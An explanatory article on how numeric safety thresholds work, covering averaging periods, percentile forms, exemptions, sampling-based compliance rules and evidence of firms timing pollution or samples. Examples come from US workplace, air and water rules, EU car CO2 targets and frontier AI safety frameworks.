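# Numeric safety thresholds and their exemptions, averaging periods and compliance rules

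## What does a numeric safety threshold consist of?

A numeric safety threshold is a number that a regulator, or a company regulating itself, sets for something measurable, with consequences if a measurement falls on the wrong side of it. A speed limit is a familiar example. Regulators set thresholds for soot in city air, lead in drinking water, solvent vapour in factories, exhaust from cars and radiation around reactors. Since 2023, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have published their own thresholds, and some governments have put AI thresholds into law.

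Two rules with the same number can permit very different amounts of exposure, although public argument about a threshold mostly concerns the number itself. The difference depends largely on the period over which inspectors average measurements, how many days above the limit they disregard, whose exposure they measure and whom the rule exempts.

### The parts

*Anatomy of Air Quality Standards* (2019), written by former US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) staff for the Environmental Protection Network, divides an air standard into four parts. These are the indicator (the substance that monitors measure), the averaging time, the form (the statistic that officials compute) and the level. According to the paper, how much protection people get depends on all the parts of all the standards together.

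The US carbon monoxide standard is a simple example. EPA's *NAAQS Table*, the agency's list of national air standards, sets the level (the number that the measured quantity must not pass) at 9 parts per million, or ppm. The averaging period is 8 hours, so twenty minutes at 15 ppm do not by themselves put a place above the level. The statistical form is a yearly count, which allows a place to go above the level once a year. The first 8-hour average above 9 ppm in a year is therefore an exceedance (a single measurement above the level) but not a violation (a breach as the rule defines it), while a second in the same year is a violation.

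Even a form as simple as "once a year" needs a compliance rule, the procedure that turns measurements into a finding. EPA's old one-hour ozone limit, which the agency revoked in 1997, was 0.12 ppm, with one exceedance allowed a year. According to EPA (2015), an area met the limit when the expected number of days per year with an hourly average above 0.12 ppm was one or fewer. Officials counted days, so five hours above 0.12 ppm in one afternoon made a single exceedance. They also used an estimate of the number of days, although the wording of the limit suggests a simple count.

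Workplace limits make explicit whom they protect. An occupational exposure limit is the highest concentration of a substance that workers may breathe. Hewett's *Interpretation and Use of Occupational Exposure Limits for Chronic Disease Agents* (1996) gives it at least three components: a concentration, an averaging time and a target. The target is the person or group whose exposure counts, which in legal limits is the individual worker. Hewett, who worked at NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace health, argued that changing any of the three produces a different limit, which may protect people less even if the concentration stays the same. The target can also be imprecise. *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction*, from ACGIH, the US professional body whose recommendations became the first federal workplace limits, describes its 8-hour values as concentrations to which "nearly all workers",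 rather than all, may be exposed day after day.

The US rule on benzene, a solvent and fuel ingredient that causes leukaemia, has all these parts and several more. Under eCFR's *Benzene*, the text in the online federal code, no employee may breathe air with more than 1 ppm of benzene as an 8-hour average, or more than 5 ppm over any 15 minutes. The 15-minute limit prevents short, high exposures that the 8-hour average would allow, such as half an hour at 16 ppm with no exposure for the rest of the shift, which averages 1 ppm. Employers must sample the air in the worker's breathing zone, using a method accurate to within 25 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. They must count exposure as though the worker wore no respirator, so they cannot lower their readings by handing out masks.

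An exemption takes a party, activity, event or measurement out of a rule. In the benzene text, the exemptions come before the limit. They include oil and gas drilling, most handling of motor fuel after it leaves bulk wholesale storage, and work with liquids that contain no more than 0.1 per cent benzene. The fuel exemption does not cover indoor sites that dispense fuel for more than four hours a day. Coke ovens are exempt from the benzene rule but have their own limit, which appears in the list of federal limits that Columbia University keeps for its laboratories.

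The last part of a threshold is the consequence of a breach. An employer whose workers breathe more than the limit must notify them in writing of the corrective action, restrict entry to the area, and draw up a written programme with a schedule for reducing exposure. If an inspector finds the overexposure, the employer can also expect a citation, which is a formal charge of a violation.

### Ten readings

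The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, has had to explain what its 8-hour limits mean (OSHA 1995). Mark Nicas, an industrial hygienist at the University of California and a former OSHA inspector, had found colleagues reading them in three ways, and he asked which was right. An invented example shows why the answer matters. A worker's 8-hour averages over ten shifts, which for simplicity make up the whole record, are 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 1.3, 0.7, 0.3, 0.8, 0.5, 1.1 and 0.6 ppm, and the level is 1 ppm throughout.

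| What "1 ppm" means | What the ten readings give | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No shift may go above it | Two shifts above | Fails |
| At most 5% of shifts may go above it | 20% of shifts above | Fails |
| The long-term mean may not go above it | Mean of 0.68 ppm | Passes |

OSHA replied that the first reading "comes closest" to its definition.

That reading is usually the strictest, but Nicas pointed out that it allows a worker to breathe exactly 1 ppm on every shift. That worker would take in nearly 50% more benzene than the invented one, whose employer is in breach. Nicas thought it more logical to regulate the long-term mean, because the cancer risk assessments behind the benzene limit are based on cumulative dose. Hewett defended the single-shift limit on practical grounds. Because exposure varies from day to day, an employer who wants nearly every shift below the limit has to keep the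 average well below it, which also lowers the lifetime dose. This is a good defence where exposures vary and employers have some reason to fear an inspection.

The definition also determines which day to measure. Nicas wrote that if no shift may exceed the level, the employer should sample on the worst day it can foresee. If the limit is a long-term mean, the employer should sample on ordinary or randomly chosen days, because a worst-day reading will nearly always overstate the mean.

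Changing the target of a limit from each worker to the group can also change whether a company complies. Suppose the ten readings come from ten workers on one shift. Their average is still 0.68 ppm, so a company that compared group averages with the limit would report compliance even though two workers were exposed to more than 1 ppm. Hewett reports that NIOSH considered this practice and rejected it for legal limits, except in groups so uniform that individual exposures barely differ from the average.

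### Limits and triggers

A limit is a level that nobody may lawfully exceed, while exceeding a trigger is lawful but starts a duty. The benzene rule has a limit of 1 ppm and a trigger, which US workplace rules call an action level, of 0.5 ppm as an 8-hour average. An employer who finds a worker exposed at or above the action level must repeat the measurement at least once a year, and must offer free medical examinations to anyone exposed at that level on 30 or more days a year. A limit can also act as a trigger, since exceeding the 1 ppm benzene limit doubles the required frequency of monitoring to every six months. In Columbia University's list, most action levels are half the corresponding limit, though lead has an action level of 30 micrograms per cubic metre and a limit of 50.

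Relaxing a limit directly allows more exposure, while relaxing a trigger can make exposure above the limit less likely to be detected. For example, an employer may stop monitoring a benzene worker after two consecutive readings below the action level, taken at least seven days apart. If the action level were higher, more employers could stop monitoring, and fewer people would find out when an exposure had risen above the limit.

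### Three kinds of threshold for AI

Thresholds for AI differ in the quantity measured. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes compute, capability and risk thresholds.

A compute threshold is a cut-off in the number of operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this poses systemic risk, and the model's provider takes on further duties.

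A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer must apply stated safeguards. Developers set most of their capability thresholds in safety frameworks, which are published policies that pair thresholds with safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example, in which the developer will add stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

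A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For AI, Koessler and colleagues could offer only a template, in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Older industries have set actual numbers. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

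Developers mostly base thresholds on capability rather than compute or risk. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, supports this choice largely on the grounds of what can be measured. Compute is easy to count, but it tracks danger poorly because better algorithms can put harmful abilities into small models, while some large models have only benign ones. The Forum would therefore use it only as a first filter. Risk is what matters, but it is hard to estimate because AI has no long accident record, its failures may be of new kinds, and the harm depends on what people do with a system after release. Capability is easier to assess than risk because testers can examine it in the model itself, and it is more closely linked to harm than compute is.

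Companies may favour that ranking because they would rather not commit to a figure for acceptable deaths, but Koessler and colleagues, writing at a research centre, reached much the same view. They recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on capability thresholds for decisions. One of their worries was that a direct limit on risk may reward whoever produces the lowest estimate. Companies have tended to leave out the first step, defining risk thresholds. Bengio and colleagues found that safety frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

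Workplace limits are stand-ins too, so using a stand-in is not a defect in itself. When NIOSH recommended a limit for coal dust, it started from a long-term average of 0.5 milligrams per cubic metre, which it judged feasible and reasonably consistent with its target for lifetime risk. It calculated that a miner with that average exposure would stay below about 1 milligram per cubic metre on 95 per cent of shifts, and recommended 1 milligram as the limit for every shift. Studies of exposed workers had linked the dust to the disease. There is no comparable body of evidence linking an AI model's test score to a probability of harm, and Koessler and colleagues thought it unclear whether the companies' capability thresholds kept risk at an acceptable level.

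Many capability thresholds also lack a level in the strict sense. "Meaningfully assist" has no unit, and two competent evaluators could disagree about whether a model does it. Among the frameworks that Bengio and colleagues tabulated, the developers xAI and Magic came closer to a number by setting thresholds as benchmark scores. Most of the thresholds in the table were triggers for further safeguards. A few worked more like limits. Meta's framework ruled out releasing a model at its "high" level and called for development to stop at "critical".

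### Why rule-makers qualify a number

Rule-makers seldom write a bare number with no averaging, exceptions or allowance for error, although it would be simpler to enforce. Their reasons have little to do with a wish to be lenient.

An escape clause is an exemption that suspends or relaxes a duty when stated conditions occur, such as events outside the operator's control. The benzene rule treats equipment failures and ruptured containers as emergencies when they cause an unexpected, significant release. In an emergency, the employer may rely on respirators instead of ventilation and other engineering controls, so the clause replaces one safeguard with another. These events are not always beyond the operator's control, since poor maintenance can also cause a drum to burst.

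Cost is a second reason. An employer that can show that engineering controls cannot feasibly bring benzene exposure down to the limit may use respirators to make up the difference, provided that it first uses the controls to lower exposure as far as it can. But EPA may not consider the cost of controlling pollution when it sets the national air standards.

Measurement error also affects whether an exposure is treated as over the limit. OSHA's *Sampling and Analysis* warns that an employee's measured exposure "will rarely be the same as the true exposure", because pumps, samples and laboratories all introduce error. With a method accurate to 25 per cent, a true exposure of 0.9 ppm can be measured as 1.1 ppm. As Hewett described it, OSHA's policy was to issue a citation only when the lower confidence limit of a measurement, roughly the lowest true value that the reading makes plausible, was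 above the legal limit. On his assumption about the size of the error, a reading would have to exceed about 1.16 ppm to bring a citation under a 1 ppm limit. The invented worker's reading of 1.3 ppm would still bring one, but the reading of 1.1 ppm would not. This allowance favours the employer, but OSHA also tells inspectors to sample the workers likely to have the highest exposures, which makes a citation more likely.

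Exposure would still vary from day to day even with perfect instruments. Hewett reproduced 36 consecutive daily measurements for one worker exposed to lead. They averaged 37 per cent of the recommended limit, and only the seventeenth exceeded it. An inspector who came only on that day would have seen an overexposed worker. OSHA accepted that such an "occasional outlier" can occur where an employer has exposure under control, and it did not ask employers to push exposures so low that no random reading could exceed the limit. But it declined to write an allowance for such outliers into the limit. Hewett observed that if the rule had allowed 5 per cent of shifts to exceed the limit, many employers would have claimed that the day of the inspection was one of them.

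## What does an averaging period do to a limit?

When inspectors average readings before comparing them with a limit, low readings offset high ones. Suppose a rule limits a pollutant's 24-hour mean to 100 units. A day with 23 hourly readings of 40 and one of 1,480 complies, because the mean is exactly 100.

The two days are equally harmful if harm is proportional to exposure. If harm grows with the square of exposure, the steady day scores 24 × 100², or 240,000, and the uneven day scores 23 × 40² + 1,480², or 2,227,200. The uneven day is then about 9.3 times as harmful, and the single hour at 1,480 accounts for 98 per cent of that day's harm.

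The gap arises because the mean of a set of squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance, which measures how widely the readings spread. For the uneven day, the mean of the squares is 10,000 + 82,800. An inspector who records only the daily mean cannot calculate the 82,800 that comes from the variance.

The general rule is that averaging does no damage where harm is linear in total dose, and costs protection where peaks do disproportionate harm. With a pollutant that is harmless below 200, for instance, the steady day hurts nobody and the uneven day does all its harm in an hour. There are also pollutants whose effect levels off at high concentrations, and for those the uneven day is the milder one. (If harm grew with the square root of exposure, it would do about 77 per cent as much harm.)

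Regulators often do not know which case applies. In *Misinterpretation and Misuse of Exposure Limits*, Hewett (2001) pointed out that for most substances the effects of high exposures lasting days, weeks or months are often unknown. Lead, benzene and silica are considered causes of slow disease, but high exposure to some substances of this kind can poison people or do irreversible damage within hours or weeks.

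An average caps peaks, but the cap rises as the averaging period lengthens. With a mean of 100 over a day, no single hour can exceed 2,400, even if the other 23 are at zero. With a mean of 100 over a year, one hour could reach 876,000. The cap is the mean multiplied by the averaging period and divided by the length of the peak.

Hewett disagreed with colleagues about single-shift workplace limits. Some of them wanted to average exposures over periods as long as fifteen years. He thought that in a few cases the longer period simply let employers offset current high exposures with earlier low ones. He also asked when anyone would step in as the high readings accumulated.

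### Seven days a year

Some rules go further than averaging and disregard the worst readings. The US daily standard for fine particles, specks of soot and dust no more than 2.5 micrometres across, is 35 micrograms per cubic metre. *Exceptional Events* (2023), a set of slides from NACAA, the association of US air agencies, defines one day above 35 as only an exceedance. A violation occurs when the 98th percentile of the daily values, averaged over three years, is above 35.

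EPA's *Appendix N to Part 50* (2025) sets out the calculation. Officials sort a year's daily values from highest to lowest. If there are between 351 and 366 values, the eighth highest is the 98th percentile. The seven days above it do not affect the result, whether they measured 36 or 600, which makes 21 disregarded days over the three years. If a monitor runs only every third day and produces about 120 values, officials use the third highest. They therefore disregard two sampled days, which represent roughly six calendar days.

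Averaging over three years also lets an area offset a bad year with cleaner ones. If the eighth-highest values for the three years are 45, 30 and 30, their mean is 35 and the area passes, even though the first year had at least eight days at 45 or more and perhaps dozens above 35. Officials also round the mean to a whole number, so 35.4 passes too. Before calculating these values, they may exclude some days affected by events such as wildfires.

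The percentile has a reasonable justification. Under a once-a-year form, like the one for carbon monoxide, the second-worst day determines compliance, and a short spell of still air can produce two bad days. The eighth-worst day, averaged over three years, more reliably shows whether a region's ordinary emissions are too high. But the daily standard then doesn't limit pollution on the seven worst days of each year, which are the most dangerous for people with asthma or heart disease.

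The limit on the yearly mean restricts how high pollution can go on the seven worst days. EPA lowered that limit from 12 micrograms to 9 in 2024 and left the daily standard unchanged. If a place averages 6 micrograms on the other 358 days, and every year is alike, its seven worst days could average about 320 micrograms under a yearly limit of 12, but only about 160 under a limit of 9.

### A second limit for the peaks

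Many rules, such as the benzene rule, pair a limit on a long average with a higher limit on a shorter period. The short-term limit adds protection only if it is lower than the peak that the long-term limit would allow by itself.

| Rule | Limit on the long average | Peak that the average alone would allow | Short-term limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene, US | 1 ppm over 8 hours | 32 ppm for 15 minutes | 5 ppm |
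| Asbestos, US, from 1988 | 0.2 fibres per cubic centimetre over 8 hours | 3.2 for 30 minutes | 1 |
| Vinyl chloride, UK, until 2003 | 3 ppm over a year | About 690 ppm for one shift in 230 | 7 ppm |
| Radiation, international recommendation | 20 millisieverts a year, averaged over 5 years | 100 millisieverts in one year | 50 millisieverts |

The radiation limits come from the International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries follow for workers. A millisievert is a unit of dose that allows for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs it reaches. Radiation protection assumes that the risk of cancer at low doses is proportional to the total dose, and averaging does the least damage when that is true. The five-year average lets a worker take a higher dose in a year of heavy maintenance and a lower one afterwards. The single-year limit of 50 millisieverts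 prevents a worker from receiving the whole five-year allowance in one year, but a worker who receives 50 in each of two years can receive nothing more in the other three.

Hewett proposed Britain's pair of limits for vinyl chloride, a carcinogenic gas used to make PVC, as a model for other hazards that cause disease slowly. Employers can compare each reading with the shift limit and use the yearly limit to check whether they are achieving the long-term aim. He suggested setting the yearly limit at no more than half the shift limit. In 2003 Britain dropped the yearly limit and cut the shift limit from 7 ppm to 3 ppm. A workplace that stays within 3 ppm on every shift must also have a yearly mean within 3 ppm, so the single limit was stricter than the pair.

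OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Asbestos, Tremolite, Anthophyllite and Actinolite* (1988) describes how the US agency removed a short-term limit and then had to put one back. The asbestos rule of 1972 allowed 2 fibres per cubic centimetre as an 8-hour average, with a ceiling of 10. In 1986 OSHA cut the average to 0.2 and dropped the ceiling. It had found no evidence of a "dose-rate" effect, in which a short, intense exposure does more harm than the same dose spread over the day, so under the general rule above an average was enough.

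Within weeks, a federal appeals court rejected that reasoning in a case about ethylene oxide, a toxic gas for which OSHA had also declined to set a short-term limit. The court held that the law requires a short-term limit whenever it would further reduce a significant risk and employers can feasibly meet it, whether or not there is a dose-rate effect. By 1988 OSHA was reconsidering the asbestos rule under a court deadline, and it set a limit of 1 fibre per cubic centimetre averaged over 30 minutes.

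The court's position is compatible with the arithmetic. If harm is linear, two days with the same total dose are equally bad, but a short-term limit can reduce the total. For a worker whose only exposure is one half-hour burst, the 8-hour limit of 0.2 allows a burst of 3.2. Capping the burst at 1 lowers the worker's average for the day to 0.063. Using a linear model, OSHA estimated the lifetime risk of death from cancer at 6.7 per 1,000 workers at the 8-hour limit and 2.3 per 1,000 for workers with one capped burst a day.

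OSHA estimated that about 35,800 workers had acceptable 8-hour averages but bursts above the new half-hour limit, and it expected the new limit to save about 118 lives over their working lifetimes. These are model results, and the gain is smaller for workers who also breathe asbestos during the rest of the day. But the mechanism is plausible. Someone who cut only a little asbestos-cement pipe could meet the 8-hour limit with an unshrouded saw because the air was clean for the rest of the day, so the half-hour limit gave the employer a reason to fit the shroud.

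### Coal dust: from five shifts to one

Fine coal dust causes black lung, an incurable disease that develops over years. Before 2014, US coal mine operators sampled the dust on five shifts every two months, and the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) compared the average with a limit of 2.0 milligrams per cubic metre. MSHA's *Lowering Miners' Exposure to Respirable Coal Mine Dust* (2014) gives example readings of 3.4, 2.7, 2.6, 0.7 and 0.5. Three of the readings are above the limit, but the average of all five is 1.98. The operator did not have to act on the three high readings, and often did not learn the results for a week or more.

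The 2014 rule lets an inspector issue a citation based on one full-shift sample if it exceeds the limit by a margin that allows for measurement error. An operator must act at once when one of its own samples is that high. Averaging still plays a part for operators' samples, where a citation requires either a high average or a set number of high readings, at first two out of five and later three out of fifteen. The rule also lowered the main limit to 1.5 milligrams from August 2016.

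In *National Mining Association v. Secretary, U.S. Department of Labor* (2016), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected two arguments from mining companies for averaging dust samples over several shifts instead of relying on one. The companies argued that a multi-shift average reflects the hazard better, because black lung comes from years of exposure, and that a single sample could be a fluke. The court reasoned that cumulative exposure results from daily exposure, and that Congress had written the limit to apply on every shift. Multi-shift averaging dated from 1972, when officials found that one sample could not measure dust accurately enough, and the court regarded it as a temporary measure until better methods arrived.

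There was fairly direct evidence that methods had improved. MSHA ran 22 tests underground, each with 16 samplers in the same dusty chamber, and NIOSH scientists used the results to check the method's accuracy against much the same standard as the benzene rule sets. Mines were also about to adopt a monitor that shows miners their exposure during the shift.

There was more disagreement about how much the change would reduce exposure. MSHA assumed that operators would reduce dust on shifts above the limit only as far as necessary and mostly leave the other shifts alone. Under the old limit, the five readings in its example would then become 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 0.7 and 0.5. The average would fall from 1.98 to 1.44, so miners' total dose would drop by about a quarter even though the limit stayed the same. Critics of the proposed version, which had a limit of 1.0, thought that operators would have to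 reduce dust on all shifts to keep the worst ones legal. For one of the dustiest jobs, they calculated that average exposure would have to fall by 92 per cent, from 1.39 milligrams to 0.11.

MSHA replied that the critics had combined differences between mines with shift-to-shift variation at a single workplace, and so had overstated the variation each operator had to control. That is a sound objection to the 92 per cent figure, but the agency admitted that it had no data to quantify the uncertainty in its own assumption. Its estimate of the health benefit also combines the effects of single-shift sampling and the lower limit, so it does not isolate the effect of ending averaging.

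Companies found compliance easier than they had feared. In the first five months, when the limit was still 2.0, 252 of 17,949 samples from underground mines (1.4 per cent) exceeded the levels that count towards a violation, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. This suggests that operators could keep nearly every shift within the limit, which weakens the case that they needed an average. These results are of little use for judging the effect on black lung, which takes far longer to appear.

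### Drinking water: from the system to the tap

An average can also cover several places. Chlorine kills germs in drinking water, but it also reacts with plant matter to form by-products, some of which cause cancer in laboratory animals. The reactions continue in the pipes, so households far from the treatment works often receive more of certain by-products than those nearby.

EPA's 1998 rule limited trihalomethanes, one large group of these chemicals, to 80 micrograms per litre as a yearly average over all the sampling points in a water system. If four points average 50, 60, 70 and 130 every year, the system average is 77.5 and the supplier complies, even though one neighbourhood's water averages 130.

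Averaging water samples across a town differs from averaging a worker's exposure over time. A worker who has a dusty morning gets a lower total dose if the afternoon is clean, but clean water on one side of town does nothing for people on the other. If harm is linear and each sampling point serves the same number of people, the expected number of illnesses is the same as if everyone drank water at 77.5, but the risk falls on the same households every year.

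In 2006 EPA kept the level at 80 but applied it to the yearly average at each sampling location. The supplier in the example would now be in violation. Monitoring had shown that some locations in complying systems regularly exceeded the level. Studies of human populations had also linked chlorinated water to bladder cancer and, less consistently, to miscarriage and other harm in pregnancy. EPA did not regard these studies as proof of cause, but it thought them sufficient reason to reduce the highest exposures.

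If the pregnancy findings are right, the reform solved only part of the problem. The average at each location still covers four quarters, so a location can comply with one quarter at 140 and three at 60. This hardly matters for a risk that builds up over decades, but a pregnancy lasts about three quarters, and a critical stage may fall within a single quarter.

### Cars: averaging across models and years

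For carbon dioxide from cars, averaging does little harm in principle, because warming depends on the total emitted and hardly at all on which car emitted it. European Union law has long applied each manufacturer's target to the average emissions of all the new cars it registers in a year, so electric models offset large petrol ones. Manufacturers may also form pools to meet a target jointly. The penalty for missing it is 95 euros per gram of excess for every car registered.

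Pooling can combine carmakers with very different emissions under one target. According to Le Journal de l'Automobile's *Émissions de CO2 : la flexibilité sur trois ans sauve les constructeurs européens* (2026), Nissan's cars averaged 123 grams of CO2 per kilometre in 2025 and those of the Chinese company BYD averaged 10. The two formed a pool that October and finished 19 grams below their joint target.

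In 2025 the EU-wide target became 93.6 grams, and manufacturers warned of up to 15 billion euros in fines. Lawmakers kept the target but lengthened the averaging period. *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) requires each manufacturer to meet its target on average over 2025 to 2027, with each year weighted by the number of cars registered. Any penalty applies to the three years together. The amendment also lets manufacturers agree to form a pool for 2025 or 2026 as late as 31 December 2027, when they will have a good idea of how far they missed their targets.

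A manufacturer with a target of 94 grams might sell a million cars a year and average 102 grams in the first year, 94 in the second and 86 in the third. Under yearly assessment it would owe 760 million euros for the first year. Under the three-year rule it owes nothing, and its cars are as clean on average as if it had hit 94 every year. But if yearly fines would have forced it down to 94 in the first year, and falling battery prices would have brought it to 86 by the third regardless, its average under yearly assessment would have been 91.3. As with the asbestos worker's clean afternoon, the longer period lets the company offset its earlier excess with an improvement it might have made anyway.

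In an announcement reproduced in DevelopmentAid's *Commission proposes flexibility to help manufacturers comply with 2025 CO2 emission targets*, the European Commission argued that averaging would protect the industry's capacity to invest in cleaner cars. A company that fell short in one year would still have to make up the difference. In 2025 the average was about 98 grams, and Le Journal de l'Automobile lists six pools that would have been fined under yearly assessment, including those of Volkswagen, Renault and Hyundai. Only three pools met their targets, according to El Español's *Nissan, BMW, Mercedes y Volvo, únicos fabricantes que cumplen con la reducción* (2026). These three gained the least from the change because they had already avoided the fine that it spared their competitors.

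Transport & Environment, a campaign group, argues that the targets work and that the industry's warnings were wrong. It calculated that European manufacturers were already 75 per cent of the way to meeting the 2025 to 2027 requirement, in a study covered by Reuters' *Studie*. Le Journal de l'Automobile's *Normes CO2 : la menace des amendes s'éloigne pour les constructeurs* (2026) gives later estimates that the pools were on average 1 gram below target for January 2025 to October 2026, and that only Volkswagen, Hyundai and SAIC were still above it.

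Both sides can use those figures. Manufacturers caught up, as the Commission had said they would, and quickly enough to suggest that more of them could have met the original deadline than had said they could. Reuters adds that high oil prices and government subsidies helped sell electric cars, so the recovery is weak evidence of what yearly fines would have done.

The larger worry is that the averaging will be repeated. The text of the 2025 amendment calls it a "one-off flexibility". But in November 2026 the European Parliament's environment committee voted for another three-year average, covering 2029 to 2031, around when the target drops to 49.5 grams. The manufacturers' association wants five years, from 2028 to 2032, as a buffer against slow demand and fines, according to 24 Chasa's *Автомобилното лоби в ЕС притиска Брюксел за драстично разхлабване на екологичните цели*. A manufacturer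 that expects a longer averaging period whenever a target tightens has less reason to be ready in the first year.

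## How is compliance decided from a limited number of measurements?

A yearly average or percentile describes a whole year, but the official who calculates it may have only a dozen readings. The official may therefore condemn a party that complies, because the samples happened to fall on its worst days, or pass one that does not, because they fell on its best. With a fixed number of samples, any change that makes one error rarer makes the other more common. The compliance rule determines the balance between these errors, even if its drafters never considered it.

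Suppose a permit lets a sewage works exceed a level 5 per cent of the time, and an inspector takes 12 samples a year at random moments. For a works exactly at that limit, each sample has a 0.05 chance of being an exceedance. The chance of 12 clean samples is 0.95¹², or 0.54. The chance of exactly one exceedance is 12 × 0.05 × 0.95¹¹, or 0.34, because any of the 12 samples could be the exceedance. There are 66 possible pairs of samples, so the chance of exactly two is 66 × 0.05² × 0.95¹⁰, or 0.10. These chances add up to 0.98, so a rule that allows up to two exceedances wrongly fails this works about 2 per cent of the time.

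By the same calculation, a works that exceeds the level 20 per cent of the time, four times as often as the permit allows, still has a 0.56 probability of passing.

| Exceedances allowed in 12 samples | Chance of failing a works at the 5% limit | Chance of passing a works that exceeds 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 7% |
| One | 12% | 27% |
| Two | 2% | 56% |
| Three | 0.2% | 79% |

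Read literally, "5 per cent" gives the rule in the top row, since one sample in 12 is 8 per cent. Under that rule, a compliant works fails nearly half the time.

Only more data can reduce both errors at once. With 52 weekly samples and five exceedances allowed, each error has about a 4 per cent chance of occurring. Repeating the yearly check also helps. The works that exceeds the limit 20 per cent of the time would have only about a 5 per cent chance of passing five years running, though it might pollute the river for years before it failed. The same arithmetic applies to any series of independent pass-or-fail results, including an AI model's results on a set of test tasks.

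### Stating the proof required

British regulators of sewage works use a table that lists how many exceedances are allowed for each number of samples in a year. It allows one exceedance for 4 to 7 samples, two for 8 to 16, three for 17 to 28, and so on up to 25 for 351 to 365. The European Union's 1991 directive on urban waste water contains the same table. Each allowance is the smallest that gives a works less than a 5 per cent chance of failing if its true exceedance rate is exactly 5 per cent, the highest rate permitted.

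The operator thus gets the benefit of the doubt, especially when samples are few. The table allows two exceedances in 12 samples, or 17 per cent, but 25 in 365, or just under 7 per cent. It does not account for the size of an exceedance, so the directive adds a cap. In normal operation, an excused sample may not be more than twice the limits for oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution.

*Setting Environmental Standards* (Barnett and O'Hagan, 2004) distinguishes ideal standards from realizable ones. An ideal standard sets a limit on the true state of the environment, such as a level that the effluent may exceed no more than 5 per cent of the time, but does not specify how to establish this from samples. A realizable standard sets a limit on the sampling result, such as no more than two exceedances in 12. An inspector can check that, but the public cannot tell from the rule how clean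 the water has to be, and its strictness changes with the number of samples. Barnett and O'Hagan wanted standards to combine a limit on the true state with the degree of statistical assurance needed to show that a party meets it, which many other rules do not do. They called this combination a statistically verifiable ideal standard.

A standard in this form must specify who bears the burden of proof. The British table places it on the regulator, who must have strong evidence of a breach. If the operator instead had to show with 95 per cent confidence that it met the limit, 12 clean samples would not be enough, because a works that exceeds the limit 20 per cent of the time still produces 12 clean samples 7 per cent of the time. The operator would need 59 clean samples in a row, the smallest number n for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05.

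That would often fail good operators too. A works that exceeded the level only 1 per cent of the time would still have a 45 per cent chance of at least one exceedance in 59 samples. Moving the burden of proof therefore tightens the limit in practice, because an operator has to stay far below it to be confident of passing.

*Taking Uncertainty Seriously*, a Canadian law article, treats the burden of proof as one of the main differences between two kinds of environmental regulation, "permissive regulation", which it calls the predominant approach in Canada, and "preventative design". US workplace policy has elements of both. In 1977, as Hewett recounts, NIOSH held that in principle each employer should be 95 per cent confident that 95 per cent of each worker's exposures were below the limit. Without assumptions about how exposures vary, this again requires 59 readings per worker, all below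 the limit. NIOSH did not expect this of small companies and recommended that they measure the most exposed workers on a single shift, reasoning that if those workers were within the limit, their colleagues were too.

### Extra water samples

The calculations so far assume that nobody chooses the number or timing of samples to influence the result, but a party that knows the rule may be able to do so.

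Under a 1989 US rule, drinking water suppliers tested for coliforms, a group of bacteria whose presence suggests that contamination can get into the pipes. A supplier that took at least 40 samples a month was in violation if more than 5 per cent of them were positive. A supplier with three positives in 40 samples (7.5 per cent) would therefore have been in violation, but if it took 20 more samples that month and all were clean, it would have had three in 60, exactly 5 per cent, and complied.

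In *Sampling out* (2009), Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead used monthly records from more than 500 Massachusetts water systems between 1993 and 2003 to test whether systems took extra samples when these could help them avoid a violation. The systems most likely to avoid a violation by oversampling were also the most likely to oversample. The researchers estimated that there would have been a significant number of additional violations without this practice.

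The Massachusetts pattern is suspicious because extra sampling was linked to whether the results could improve a supplier's legal position. A supplier may innocently take more samples after a positive result to find the contamination, but that reason would apply whether or not the results could affect compliance. Extra samples also make an estimate more accurate if the supplier decides on them in advance. The 5 per cent rule was harsh on borderline systems, since a supplier whose true rate was exactly 5 per cent would have failed in about 32 per cent of months with 40 samples. The motive of any one operator cannot be inferred from the overall pattern.

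### Air on unmonitored days

Many US monitors for airborne particles have run only one day in six, because a technician has to fit and collect a filter for each sample. In 1993 EPA estimated the yearly cost of a site at roughly $21,000 on that schedule and $41,000 with daily sampling. The agency published the calendar of sampling days a year ahead.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings of airborne particles to compare the scheduled day in each six-day monitoring cycle with the five unscheduled days. The readings covered the air above 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was flat across the five unmonitored days and 1.6 per cent lower on the monitored day, a difference similar to that between weekdays and weekends. The gap was more than 7 per cent in months after a county's fine-particle average had exceeded the yearly limit, then 15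 micrograms per cubic metre, and close to zero after a month of clean air.

A six-day cycle rotates through the days of the week, so weekly working patterns cannot easily explain the gap. Zou tested other innocent explanations by looking at sites where nobody had a reason to time pollution around the schedule. He found no gap around sites with daily monitoring, or around more than 800 sites that followed the six-day calendar for toxic pollutants with no legal limit. At 490 other sites, a gap of about 2.1 per cent closed after officials retired the monitor, because pollution rose on the former monitoring days. This suggests that somebody had been reducing pollution on those days rather than moving it to others.

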